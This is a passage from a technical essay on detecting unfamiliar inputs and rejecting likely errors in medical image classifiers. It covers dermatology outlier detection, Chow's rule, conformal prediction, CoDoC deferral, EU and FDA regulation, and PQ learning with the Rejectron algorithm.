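*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021), a study by Google researchers, tested methods for detecting diseases that were new to a classifier. Its results describe the methods of that time, but its design is still useful because the unfamiliar images showed real skin conditions that could plausibly turn up in the same clinic. Such conditions are harder to detect than images of an unrelated subject.

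According to Guha Roy and Ren, the dataset had 26 conditions with at least 100 images each, which the classifier had to name, and 199 rarer ones, which counted as outliers. The researchers split the rare conditions into 68 for training, 66 for validation and 65 for testing, so those in the test set were all new to the detector. The test set had 1,192 images of known conditions and 937 of rare ones, which made up 44% of the total, more than twice their share in the earlier dermatology study.

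The researchers compared their method with a reject class that grouped all 68 rare training conditions together. Their own classifier gave each rare training condition its own class, which made 94 classes in total. For an image x, the probability that it shows an outlier is the sum over the rare classes:

P_out(x) = Σⱼ pⱼ(x), where j runs over the 68 rare training conditions.

This sum is also the detector's score. The hierarchical outlier detection loss combines a detailed task with a coarse one:

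L = −log p_y(x) + λ[−log P_group(x)].

P_group is P_out if the training image shows a rare condition and 1 − P_out if it shows a known one. The first term trains the classifier to identify the exact condition, and the second trains it to separate rare conditions from known ones.

Suppose a training image shows a rare condition and the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.2. In the first case, it gives another 0.5 to other rare conditions. In the second, it gives the remaining 0.8 to known conditions. The detailed loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61 in both cases, but the coarse loss is −ln 0.7 = 0.36 in the first and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 in the second. The penalty is therefore smaller for confusing two rare conditions than for mistaking a rare condition for a known one.

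Guha Roy and Ren report results for four ways of pretraining the network. ImageNet and BiT-L pretraining use labelled everyday photographs. SimCLR learns by matching altered versions of the same image, and MICLe extends this to several images of the same patient's condition.

| Pretraining | AUROC with a reject class | AUROC with the hierarchical loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-L | 0.756 | 0.794 | 0.038 |
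| ImageNet | 0.747 | 0.770 | 0.023 |
| MICLe | 0.767 | 0.788 | 0.021 |
| SimCLR | 0.752 | 0.772 | 0.020 |

The new loss improved every result, and Guha Roy and Ren report that it also outperformed other methods that train with outliers. The researchers then combined networks with different pretraining and losses, which they called a diverse ensemble. It was better than an ensemble of networks with the same design and pretraining, both at detecting rare conditions and at naming known ones.

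These results support the idea that some rare conditions can help a classifier detect others. But even the best network in the table would rank a random image of an unseen condition as more familiar than a random image of a known one about 21% of the time. A clinic using it would have to choose between many missed conditions and many unnecessary rejections.

Guha Roy and Ren also tried to weigh these mistakes against each other. They gave a penalty of 1 for mistaking one known condition for another or for labelling a rare condition as a known one, 0.5 for rejecting a known condition, and 0 for a correct decision. Their method had a lower total penalty than the reject class at every threshold they compared. They describe the penalties as simplifications, intended to give a rough idea of the effect on users' trust.

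If the model predicts on all 1,000 scans from the hospital in the first section, the total penalty is 235, one for each wrong prediction. A perfect detector of the new disease reduces this to 135. The imperfect detector from that section made about 168 wrong predictions and rejected 45 scans of known diseases, for a total of about 191. On these assumptions, even a fairly poor detector of the new disease is worth having. With the same penalties, a perfect detector of the new hospital would be worse than no detector, because it would reject every scan and bring the total to 450.

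### What regulators ask for

Anthony and colleagues say that recent American and European regulatory guidance has highlighted the need for machine-learning systems to handle out-of-distribution inputs. For Europe, they cite the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, not the law the EU adopted in 2024. A model could also handle such inputs by generalising to them, so this need alone doesn't favour a detector.

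Article 15 of the adopted Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Developers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which can include backup or fail-safe plans. Recital 75 mentions mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when it operates outside set boundaries. An OOD detector could serve that purpose, but the recital only explains the requirement and doesn't create a separate duty.

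Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, disregard or override its output, and stop it. A warning that an image is unfamiliar could help a doctor oversee such a system. Neither article requires this warning, and a developer might meet the requirements with other forms of monitoring.

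These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a National Law Review article from July 2026, reports that amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before they go on sale. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), includes recommendations on risk assessment, validation and performance monitoring. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can use another approach if it satisfies the law, so it cannot require them all to include a detector for unfamiliar inputs. However, the FDA plans to decide what testing a device needs based on its risks, so it might still ask an individual manufacturer for evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

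The FDA has put the final version of this guidance on its agenda's B-list, the lower of two priority levels. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

The American document that Anthony and colleagues cite is an earlier version of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It covers plans for modifying an AI device after release, which might include retraining it on new data. The agency is also considering rules for generative AI medical devices. Its August 2026 discussion paper covers how to evaluate and monitor them, but National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper sets no current regulatory expectations.

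### When the model is right about an unfamiliar input

The main objection to this position is that a model may be right about an unfamiliar input. In the example of the 1,000 scans, a detector that perfectly identified scans from the new hospital discarded 765 correct predictions.

Anthony and colleagues reply that a prediction can be correct by coincidence without being trustworthy. If ink completely covers 100 lesions, of which 90 are benign and 10 malignant, a model that calls them all benign is right 90 times but misses every cancer. Its correct answers contain no information about the individual patients, so a doctor loses nothing by discarding them.

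This reply is convincing when the image no longer contains the evidence, but it doesn't apply when the model can still use the evidence in the image. If 50 of the 100 lesions were benign and 50 malignant, calling them all benign would give only 50 correct answers, so a model that classified 90 correctly would have to be using information from the images. Rejecting these images, however unusual they looked, would discard useful predictions.

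Anthony and colleagues accept that covariate shifts range from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible, and that researchers have no universal boundary between the two. The detectors' scores don't provide one either, because a distance score measures how far an image is from the training data, and an unusual image may still show the disease clearly.

A supporter of detection can still argue that rejection is the safer way to begin at a new hospital. The hospital can run the classifier on the rejected scans without showing its predictions to the doctors, who diagnose the patients as usual. It can then compare the two sets of diagnoses. If the classifier was right about nearly all the rejected scans of one kind, including those of patients with serious disease, the hospital can start accepting its predictions for scans of that kind. Until then, some patients will wait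 for a doctor when the classifier could have given them a correct answer sooner.

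## The case for rejecting only what the model is likely to get wrong

Needless rejections and wrong predictions both do harm, and a clinic can weigh one against the other for each scan. People who favour rejecting only likely errors care about unfamiliarity only as a sign that the model may be wrong. They would accept a prediction on an odd-looking scan if it is likely to be right, and would reject one that is likely to be wrong even when the scan looks familiar.

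### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong prediction costs 1 and a rejection costs c, which covers the doctor's time, the patient's wait and the chance that the doctor is wrong too. Let e(x) be the probability that the model's prediction for scan x is wrong. Accepting the prediction costs e(x) on average, and rejecting it costs c. The system should therefore reject when

e(x) > c.

The total loss is the sum of the losses for all patients, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss for each patient also minimises the expected total. Researchers call this Chow's rule, after Chow's 1957 paper on character recognition. If a rejection is a fifth as bad as an error, the system should reject every scan with more than a 20% chance of error, whichever hospital it came from.

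We can apply the same costs to the 1,000 scans from the first section, of which 900 show known diseases and 100 show a new one.

| Policy | Errors | Rejections | Cost at c = 0.2 | Cost at c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict on every scan | 235 | 0 | 235 | 235 |
| Reject every scan | 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Perfect detector of the new disease | 135 | 100 | 155 | 145 |
| Accuracy on known diseases raised to 95% | 145 | 0 | 145 | 145 |
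| Higher accuracy and perfect detector of the new disease | 45 | 100 | 65 | 55 |
| Perfect detector of wrong predictions | 0 | 235 | 47 | 23.5 |

At c = 0.1, sending every scan to a doctor results in a lower loss than using either the detector or the more accurate model alone. The original model has a 15% chance of error on a known disease, which is above the 10% threshold set by Chow's rule, so its predictions aren't worth using even after a detector has removed the new disease. Raising accuracy to 95% cuts that chance to 5%, which makes predictions on known diseases worth accepting. The more accurate model still needs a detector for scans of the new disease, because it always gets them wrong (e(x) = 1).

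A better estimate of e(x) can also lower the cost without any retraining. Suppose the original model has a 5% chance of error on 700 of the known-disease scans and a 50% chance on the other 200, so that it still makes 135 errors on them in total. A system that could recognise those 200 scans and the 100 scans of the new disease would reject all 300 and make 35 errors on the rest. At c = 0.1 the total cost is 65, compared with 100 for rejecting everything. The 200 difficult scans may look familiar, in which case a detector of unfamiliar images would accept them.

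Errors are rarely all equally harmful. Suppose a missed cancer carries a penalty of 10, a false alarm 1 and a rejection 0.2, and let p be the probability that a lesion is cancerous. The expected penalty is 10p for calling the lesion benign and 1 − p for calling it malignant. Rejection has the lowest expected penalty when p is between 2% and 80%.

This partly answers Anthony and colleagues' objection that a correct prediction may be a coincidence. If all errors carry a penalty of 1 and c = 0.2, Chow's rule accepts "benign" for every ink-covered lesion, since each has only a 10% chance of being malignant. With the higher penalty for a missed cancer, it rejects them all.

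### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) apply this view to runtime monitors, components that discard unsafe predictions while a system is in use. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, and argue that researchers should judge a monitor by how well it rejects inputs outside that scope, a task for which OOD detection is only a proxy.

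They also argue that OOD has no clear boundary. When they brightened a set of everyday images in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. It would be arbitrary to pick one step as the point where the images become OOD. It is usually much clearer whether the classifier labelled a given image correctly.

Recall and precision measure how well the proxy works. Recall is the share of wrong predictions that the monitor rejects, and precision is the share of rejected predictions that are wrong. Among the 1,000 scans, a perfect detector of the new disease has a precision of 100% but a recall of only 43%, because it accepts 135 of the 235 wrong predictions. A perfect detector of the new hospital has a precision of 23.5% and a recall of 100%.

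Guérin and colleagues tested the proxy on three datasets of small images of everyday objects or house numbers. They paired each dataset with nine unfamiliar sets. Three had new classes, three had changes in brightness, blur or pixelation, and three had adversarial attacks, which are small alterations designed to fool a model. Testing two networks on each pair gave 54 scenarios. The researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector.

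Even for new classes, the detector's median recall was below 0.93, so in most of these scenarios it missed more than 7% of the errors. It missed a larger share under the other shifts, where it also rejected many correct predictions. The figures depend on the mix of images, because a test with more new-class images contains more errors for the detector to catch.

The researchers then compared six real detectors, and the ranking changed with the task. Outside-the-Box, which checks whether an input's features fall within the ranges found in training, had the highest recall for errors but didn't stand out at finding OOD images. Removing the classifier's mistakes from the data used to fit this detector raised its average recall from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no loss of precision.

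Some later work on monitoring has adopted this approach. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the inputs are in-distribution. But a test that only counts right and wrong answers also gives a monitor credit for accepting predictions that are correct by chance. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a stricter criterion for aircraft, which would discard a prediction if the network's internal representation lacked the features its predictions normally rely on, even if the output looked confident.

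### Which scores find errors

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compares scores from four research fields that all aim to catch a classifier's mistakes but rarely test their methods against each other. It evaluates the scores by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), the error rate among accepted cases averaged over all thresholds.

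For example, suppose a model classifies four scans and gets one wrong. If it is least confident in the wrong prediction, accepting the scans one at a time, from most to least confident, gives error rates of 0, 0, 0 and 1/4. Their average, the AURC, is 0.06. If the wrong prediction has the second-lowest confidence, the rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.15. The AURC falls when the model makes fewer errors or when the score ranks them better, so researchers can also use it to compare methods that change the classifier.

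None of the published methods beat the maximum softmax probability, the simplest confidence score, across a realistic range of shifts. Methods from OOD detection did best when the unfamiliar images showed an unrelated subject, such as house numbers given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Under covariate shift, the softmax scores usually did much better than those methods.

Softmax confidence can still work poorly at a new hospital. On Camelyon17-WILDS, the lymph node dataset, its AURC for a convolutional network rose from 0.010 on familiar hospitals to 0.143 on a new one, so the average error rate among accepted patches went from about 1% to 14%. Deep Gamblers, a method with a more specialised score, did better than softmax on the familiar hospitals, at 0.004, but worse on the new one, at 0.218. Another method, ConfidNet, slightly beat softmax on the new hospital, at 0.132. Results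 on this dataset varied so much that Jaeger and colleagues averaged over ten training runs.

A numerical problem can make the softmax score look worse than it is. Computers often round very high probabilities to exactly 1, which erases the differences between them. Developers can fix this without retraining the model by calculating the probabilities more precisely, which for one network raised the AUROC for finding errors from 0.86 to 0.95.

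In *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?*, Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava want a system to reject every image from a new class but only the misclassified images under covariate shift. This fits Chow's rule, but the score that works best for one part of the task may do badly on the other.

Researchers tested a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a series of patches, on breast tissue images. ViM, a score that combines the network's features and logits, detected tumour types missing from training with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for softmax confidence. The researchers then applied blur, colour changes and other corruptions to images of familiar types and measured how well each score ranked the resulting errors. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect, ViM scored 21 and softmax confidence scored 42. A pathology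 laboratory that expects both new tumour types and corrupted images may need more than one score.

### Conformal prediction for prostate biopsies

A clinic cannot tell from a high AUROC or a low AURC how many errors to expect at a particular threshold. Conformal prediction addresses this by producing a set of possible labels and limiting how often the set omits the correct one.

The developer sets aside some labelled cases for calibration. Each gets a nonconformity score s = 1 − p_y(x), where p_y(x) is the probability the model gave the correct label y. For a new case, the method tries every possible label and calculates the score the case would have if that label were correct. It then finds the share of scores that are at least this high, counting the new case along with the calibration cases. The label goes into the prediction set if this share exceeds ε, the error rate the clinic will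 tolerate. If the set contains exactly one label, that label is the prediction, but if it contains several or none, the case goes to a doctor.

Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and ε is 5%. Scoring the new case under its correct label brings the number of scores to 100. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The method omits the correct label only when the new score is one of the five highest, which happens 5% of the time. This argument can fail with a new scanner. If the scanner makes the model less accurate, correct labels get lower probabilities, so more than 5% of the new scores rank in the top five.

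The error limit ε applies to all patients taken together, so the error rate among accepted predictions can be much higher. Suppose a system with ε = 5% separates cancer from benign tissue in 1,000 patients and omits the correct label for 50 of them. If 800 patients get both labels, the correct one is always included, so all 50 errors fall among the other 200. If each of these 200 gets a single label, a quarter of the accepted predictions are wrong.

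In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) applied the method to prostate biopsies from a Swedish screening trial. They trained a model on 6,951 biopsies and calibrated the prediction sets on another 837, separately for benign tissue and cancer. The test set had 794 biopsies from other men, processed in the same laboratory and digitised on the same scanners. The model alone made 14 errors in detecting cancer. With a tolerated error rate of 0.1%, the conformal system made one error and flagged 175 biopsies, or 22%.

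If each error counts as a loss of 1 and each review of a flagged case as a loss of c, the system's total loss is 1 + 175c, compared with 14 for the model alone. The system is therefore worth using only if a review is less than about 7% as bad as an error, which may well be true when an error could mean a missed cancer.

The tolerated rate is also lower than the calibration data can guarantee. The data included 366 cancers, and a new cancer will score higher than all of them about once in 367 cases by chance. Guaranteeing an error rate of one in 1,000 would need a larger calibration set.

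Olsson and colleagues also collected 179 biopsies with rare tissue types that were scarce or absent in the model's training data. The model alone made 44 errors. The conformal system made 3 but flagged 143 biopsies (80%), so its error rate on the 36 it accepted was about 8%. Many of the flags were unnecessary. The set included 108 benign samples that resemble cancer, and the model alone had classified 74 of them correctly. The conformal system flagged 106 and wrongly called the other two cancer.

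The guarantee failed when the researchers trained on images from one scanner and tested on images from another, with the error rate above the tolerated rate at every level. Predictions were also poorly calibrated on slides from two outside laboratories. A statistical test could detect the change from 49 biopsies for the new scanner, and from 10 and 12 for the two laboratories. The test could warn a hospital early that the system needs recalibrating, but it doesn't correct the predictions.

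*Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) brings conformal prediction to lung cancer slides, and its guarantee still requires exchangeable data.

### Confidence thresholds for lung cancer slides

In *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) trained models to distinguish two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. They ran each small section of a slide through the network 30 times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measured uncertainty by how much the predictions varied. They combined the results from the sections into a score for the slide and set the thresholds from the training data alone. Earlier studies had often chosen thresholds after looking at the validation data, which a hospital starting to use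 a model can't do.

With 941 training slides, the ordinary model was right for 85.3% of patients in a large external dataset. Accuracy among high-confidence predictions was 97.5%. On 190 slides from the Mayo Clinic, accuracy rose from 94.1% to 100% when only high-confidence predictions were counted. Across models trained on different amounts of data, 66% to 100% of patients in the large dataset and 71% to 95% of those at Mayo got a high-confidence prediction.

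The researchers then used the model on the same two types of cancer in other organs. The confidence threshold greatly reduced errors on adenocarcinomas but made much less difference on squamous cancers, where the model was already very accurate.

| Cancers outside the lung | Slides | Accuracy without rejection | Share accepted | Accuracy among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squamous cell | 700 | 98.6% | 66.0% | 99.8% |
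| Adenocarcinoma | 2,456 | 76.3% | 59.4% | 95.2% |

For the adenocarcinomas, rejecting 998 slides avoided about 510 errors, which is worthwhile if a rejection does less than about half as much harm as an error. For the squamous cancers, rejecting 238 slides avoided about 9 errors, so a rejection would have to do less than 4% as much harm as an error. All of these slides came from unfamiliar organs, but the value of rejecting them depended on how often the model was wrong.

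The threshold was less reliable when neither answer could be correct. The model gave a high-confidence diagnosis for 862 (21.5%) of 4,015 slides showing other kinds of tumour. Chow's rule would reject all of these slides because either diagnosis would be wrong, but the model's uncertainty didn't reflect that.

### Deferring when the doctor is more likely to be right

Rejecting a prediction helps only if the doctor does better than the model on that case. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that learns when the doctor is likely to do better. It works with an existing diagnostic model and needs only the model's confidence score, the doctor's opinion and the true diagnosis for each of a set of past patients.

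When the model says that a patient has the disease, deferring changes the result only if the doctor disagrees. This helps if the patient is healthy and does harm if the patient is ill. Let λ be the weight on sensitivity and 1 − λ the weight on specificity. CoDoC should then defer when

(1 − λ) q(z, doctor says healthy | healthy) > λ q(z, doctor says healthy | ill),

where q estimates how common each combination is at score z. A matching comparison covers the patients whom the model calls healthy. CoDoC smooths these estimates, because a small set of past patients may contain very few with the disease at any given score.

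Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two readers examine each image and a third may settle disagreements. This procedure had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. When CoDoC deferred to the procedure on selected cases, sensitivity was 68.3% and specificity was 96.9%, and the number of human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. Nobody used the system to treat these patients, and Google DeepMind (2023) calls the setting hypothetical in its announcement.

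In tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial models, raising their specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points while sending about 26% to 34% of the X-rays to a radiologist. It didn't help the two best models. To see whether a better rule would help them, the researchers fitted a much more flexible one directly to the test data, but even this gained almost nothing. Either the radiologists were too rarely right where these models were wrong, or the confidence score couldn't be used to identify those cases.

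CoDoC also improved results at a US screening centre whose patients were not in the diagnostic model's training data. The model was less accurate there than in England. CoDoC raised specificity by 4.9 points over the model alone and by 3.2 points over a single human reader, while roughly half of the images still needed a human reading. But the researchers first tuned CoDoC on 8,783 cases from the same population, including 139 cancers. They report that tuning it on only 40 local cases also improved results.

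### Estimating the chance of error without labels

The main weakness of this position is that Chow's rule needs the true probability of error, and a hospital without labelled scans has only an estimate. Suppose a model gives 200 scans at a new hospital a confidence of 95%, but is right about only 70% of them. The estimated error rate of 5% is below c = 0.1, so the system accepts all 200. This costs 60, whereas rejecting them would have cost 20, and the hospital could not detect the mistake from the model's output.

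Measuring how well a monitor finds errors, which Guérin and colleagues call easy, is easy only on benchmarks, where the images already have labels.

Conformal prediction doesn't remove the need for local labels. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that its guarantee can fail when the images or the mix of diagnoses changes. Suppose the prediction sets contain the correct label for 98% of benign cases and 70% of malignant ones. If 10% of cases are malignant, the sets contain the correct label 95.2% of the time. If half are malignant, this falls to 84%, even though the images within each class haven't changed. Calibrating each class separately, as Olsson and colleagues did, deals with this problem but not with a new scanner that changes the images.

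In *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026), researchers predicted deaths from sepsis using patients' gene activity. They held out each of four patient groups in turn and aimed for prediction sets that contained the true outcome 90% of the time. The actual rate varied substantially between groups, and good predictive performance didn't guarantee a rate near the target. The rate came close to 90% when the researchers calibrated the sets with labels from the held-out group.

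Newer methods are designed to make the sets more reliable under shift. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports improvements on the lymph node images, but 90% of the target data came from the training hospital and only 10% from another. Target data entirely from a new hospital would be a harder test.

A hospital can directly estimate how often accepted predictions are wrong by having a doctor check a random sample of them. If the doctor checks 300 and finds no errors, the hospital can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted predictions are wrong.

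Until a doctor has made those checks, unfamiliarity is still a useful warning that the confidence score may be wrong. In the earlier two-feature example, the model's confidence score was close to 100% for a scan far from its training data. Chow's rule, applied to the model's confidence alone, would accept that prediction at almost any cost of rejection. A developer could instead use the model's mistakes at several hospitals to estimate the chance of error from both confidence and distance. The estimate will be accurate at another hospital only if the same combination of scores means about the same risk of error there.

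## What can be guaranteed on an unseen domain

Without labelled scans from a new hospital, nobody can check whether a model's score means the same risk there as elsewhere. Developers can still prove limits on the model's errors, but only by assuming something about how the new hospital's data relate to the training data, and the assumptions needed for generalisation differ from those needed for rejection.

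### A model that must always answer

Suppose that every scan falls into one of two regions. Region A contains dark scans, like all those from the training hospital, and region B contains bright ones. In region A, a scan shows disease exactly when it has a shadow. Two labelling rules then fit the training data perfectly:

- Rule 1: a shadow means disease in both regions.
- Rule 2: a shadow means disease in region A, but in region B it means the patient is healthy, and a scan without one shows disease.

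Both rules are consistent with covariate shift, because each gives a scan the same correct label at every hospital. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 scans at a new hospital are in region B. Any prediction for one of these scans is right under one rule and wrong under the other. The model's errors on them under the two rules therefore add up to 600, so it makes at least 300 errors under at least one rule. In general, if a share Q(B) of the new scans is in region B, no training method can guarantee an error rate below Q(B)/2. More labelled scans from the training hospital wouldn't help, and neither would unlabelled scans from the new one, because none of them gives the label of a scan in region B.

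A supporter of generalisation could reply that rule 2 is implausible, since a doctor would expect a shadow to mean the same thing on a brighter scan. A developer who excludes rule 2 can predict correctly in region B if rule 1 is true, but the guarantee then depends on medical judgement rather than on the data.

Another common assumption limits how much more often any kind of input can occur in the new domain than in training. Let P be the distribution of the training inputs and Q that of the new ones. If Q(x) ≤ M·P(x) for every input x, the model's error rate on Q is at most M times its error rate on P. If the error rate is 2% at the training hospital and M = 3, it can't exceed 6% at the new one. No value of M works in the two-region example, because bright scans never occur under P. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2012 result by Ben-David and Urner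 that learning under covariate shift is intractable in the worst case without assumptions such as P covering every input that occurs under Q.

### When invariant training fails

Invariant risk minimisation looks for features that have the same relation to the diagnosis at every training hospital. It is meant to work even when the new hospital is very different. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out when it does. In the paper's model, each scan has some invariant features and d_e environmental features, whose relation to the diagnosis varies between hospitals. The paper assumes unlimited data from each of E training hospitals, so the failures it finds don't come from small samples.

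In the linear case, if there are more hospitals than environmental features (E > d_e) and the hospitals differ in sufficiently varied ways, the method finds the best predictor that uses only invariant features. If E ≤ d_e, the solution with the lowest training loss also relies on environmental features. Data from each extra hospital shows that some combinations of these features are unreliable, but with 5 hospitals and 20 environmental features, other combinations still look invariant across all five. Rosenfeld and colleagues think environments are unlikely to outnumber environmental features in practice.

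A non-linear predictor can use only invariant features on inputs close to the training data and all the features elsewhere. With 100 environmental features, one such predictor matches the best invariant predictor on at least 99.999% of the training data, and its penalty for relying on other features is close to zero. At a hospital that differs enough from the training hospitals, it makes almost the same predictions as an ordinarily trained model. If the environmental features have the opposite relation to the diagnosis there, it can be wrong about nearly every patient.

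This failure resembles the two-region example because the penalty constrains the model only where there are training scans. The result proves that a bad solution can score well on the training objective, but it doesn't prove that training will always find that solution. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the practical linear version of the method can also miss invariances in very simple problems and then generalise worse than ordinary training.

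### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues get around the impossibility by letting the model reject inputs and by giving the learner unlabelled inputs from the new domain. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled ones from Q. It produces a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which h may predict. If f is the true labelling rule, then with high probability the result must satisfy two conditions:

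- Error on the new domain: Pr[x ∈ S and h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for x from Q.
- Rejection on the training domain: Pr[x ∉ S] ≤ ε for x from P.

As in conformal prediction, ε limits errors as a share of all patients, so the error rate among accepted predictions can be much higher.

The limit on rejections at the training hospital rules out a system that rejects everything. There can't be a similar limit at the new hospital, because all of its scans might be in region B, where any prediction could be wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues instead prove that

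rejection rate on Q ≤ rejection rate on P + TV(P, Q).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs. If the new hospital's dark scans are distributed like the training scans, the distance in the example is 60%. A system that rejects 5% of scans at the training hospital could then reject up to 65% at the new one. If the two hospitals' scans don't overlap at all, the distance is 100% and the limit is useless.

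According to Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, this guarantee requires both rejection and unlabelled data from Q. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 1% of patients at the training hospital. The new hospital might treat mostly patients of that kind. Someone who chooses the rejection rule in advance can't know which kinds of patient will become common, but a batch of unlabelled scans from the new hospital can show this.

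Goldwasser and colleagues tested selective classification on handwritten letters. They trained a classifier on eight lower-case letters and used two test sets, each half ordinary letters and half unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar half was capital letters in one set and near-copies of letters the classifier had misclassified in the other. SelectiveNet, a selective classifier that doesn't use the test set to decide what to reject, did well on the capitals but failed on the near-copies. A simple version of the researchers' own method made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters on both test sets.

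### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues call their main algorithm Rejectron. It needs a fixed class of possible classifiers, and works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Find another classifier c in the class that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining new examples as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of all the new examples, reject every input on which they differ and go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

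Formally, step 2 maximises

(disagreement on the new examples) − Λ × (disagreement on the training examples),

with Λ = n + 1. A single disagreement on a training example therefore outweighs any number of disagreements on new ones.

If the true rule f is in the class and the labels contain no errors, the algorithm can't stop while h is wrong about more than a share ε of the new examples. Since h and f agree on all the training examples, step 2 could choose f as c, and the disagreement would be large enough to continue. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the new examples, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never rejects a training example, so it rejects few future patients at the training hospital.

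Suppose the class contains only the two rules from the example and step 1 chooses rule 1. Rule 2 agrees with rule 1 on every dark scan and disagrees on all 600 bright ones, so Rejectron rejects region B. No disagreements remain, so the algorithm stops.

| Policy | Wrong if rule 1 is true | Wrong if rule 2 is true | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply rule 1 to every scan | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| Guess at random in region B | about 300 | about 300 | 0 |
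| Rejectron | 0 | 0 | 600 |

If the developer removes rule 2 from the class, Rejectron accepts every bright scan. It rejects scans because the training data don't determine their diagnosis, and an unfamiliar appearance alone isn't enough. With rule 2 in the class, however, it discards 600 correct predictions if rule 1 is true.

A simpler approach is to train a model to tell new inputs from training inputs and reject those that are clearly new. Kalai and Kanade give an example in which this fails. The classifiers are straight lines through the origin, each giving one label to points on one side and the opposite label to points on the other. The training data contain only a point u and its opposite, −u. The new data also contain v and −v, whose labels remain uncertain. The system should reject v and −v, but no line through the origin can separate them from u and −u, because opposite points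 always fall on opposite sides. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first divides the inputs by predicted label, then separates new from familiar inputs within each part.

How small ε can be depends on the amount of data and on the VC dimension d of the class, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron's error rate on Q is at most 2ε* and its rejection rate on P at most ε*, where

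ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

Even a very simple class needs a lot of data. One such class contains the rules that classify a patient as ill when a single measurement falls inside some interval, for which d = 2. For δ = 5%, 10,000 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled examples guarantee only an error rate of at most 26% and a rejection rate of at most 13%. With a million of each, the limits are about 3% and 1.5%. A system may do much better in practice, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the √(d/n) rate for every class, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

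### Refusing a whole hospital

A hospital could also decide once whether to use the model, rather than scan by scan. In testable learning with distribution shift, the learner may refuse the entire new distribution if it detects a shift, but it must predict accurately if there is none. In the two-region example, it could refuse all the new hospital's data and lose its predictions on the 400 dark scans too.

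Earlier algorithms of this kind could reject a hospital's data because of a tiny shift from the training inputs. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) gives versions that accept test data with a total variation distance of up to about ε from the training inputs. It also gives much faster algorithms for PQ learning of several classes, including linear classifiers. The algorithms look for and reject regions where nearly all the new inputs are outliers. But the results assume that the training inputs follow a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, which isn't true of medical images.

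Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) tried to make Rejectron's idea practical in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. They point out that the original algorithm handles only two classes and has no way to control overfitting. It also copies every labelled example many times, so each step needs about n² training examples for a set of n, or ten billion for a set of 100,000 scans. They weight the examples instead of copying them.

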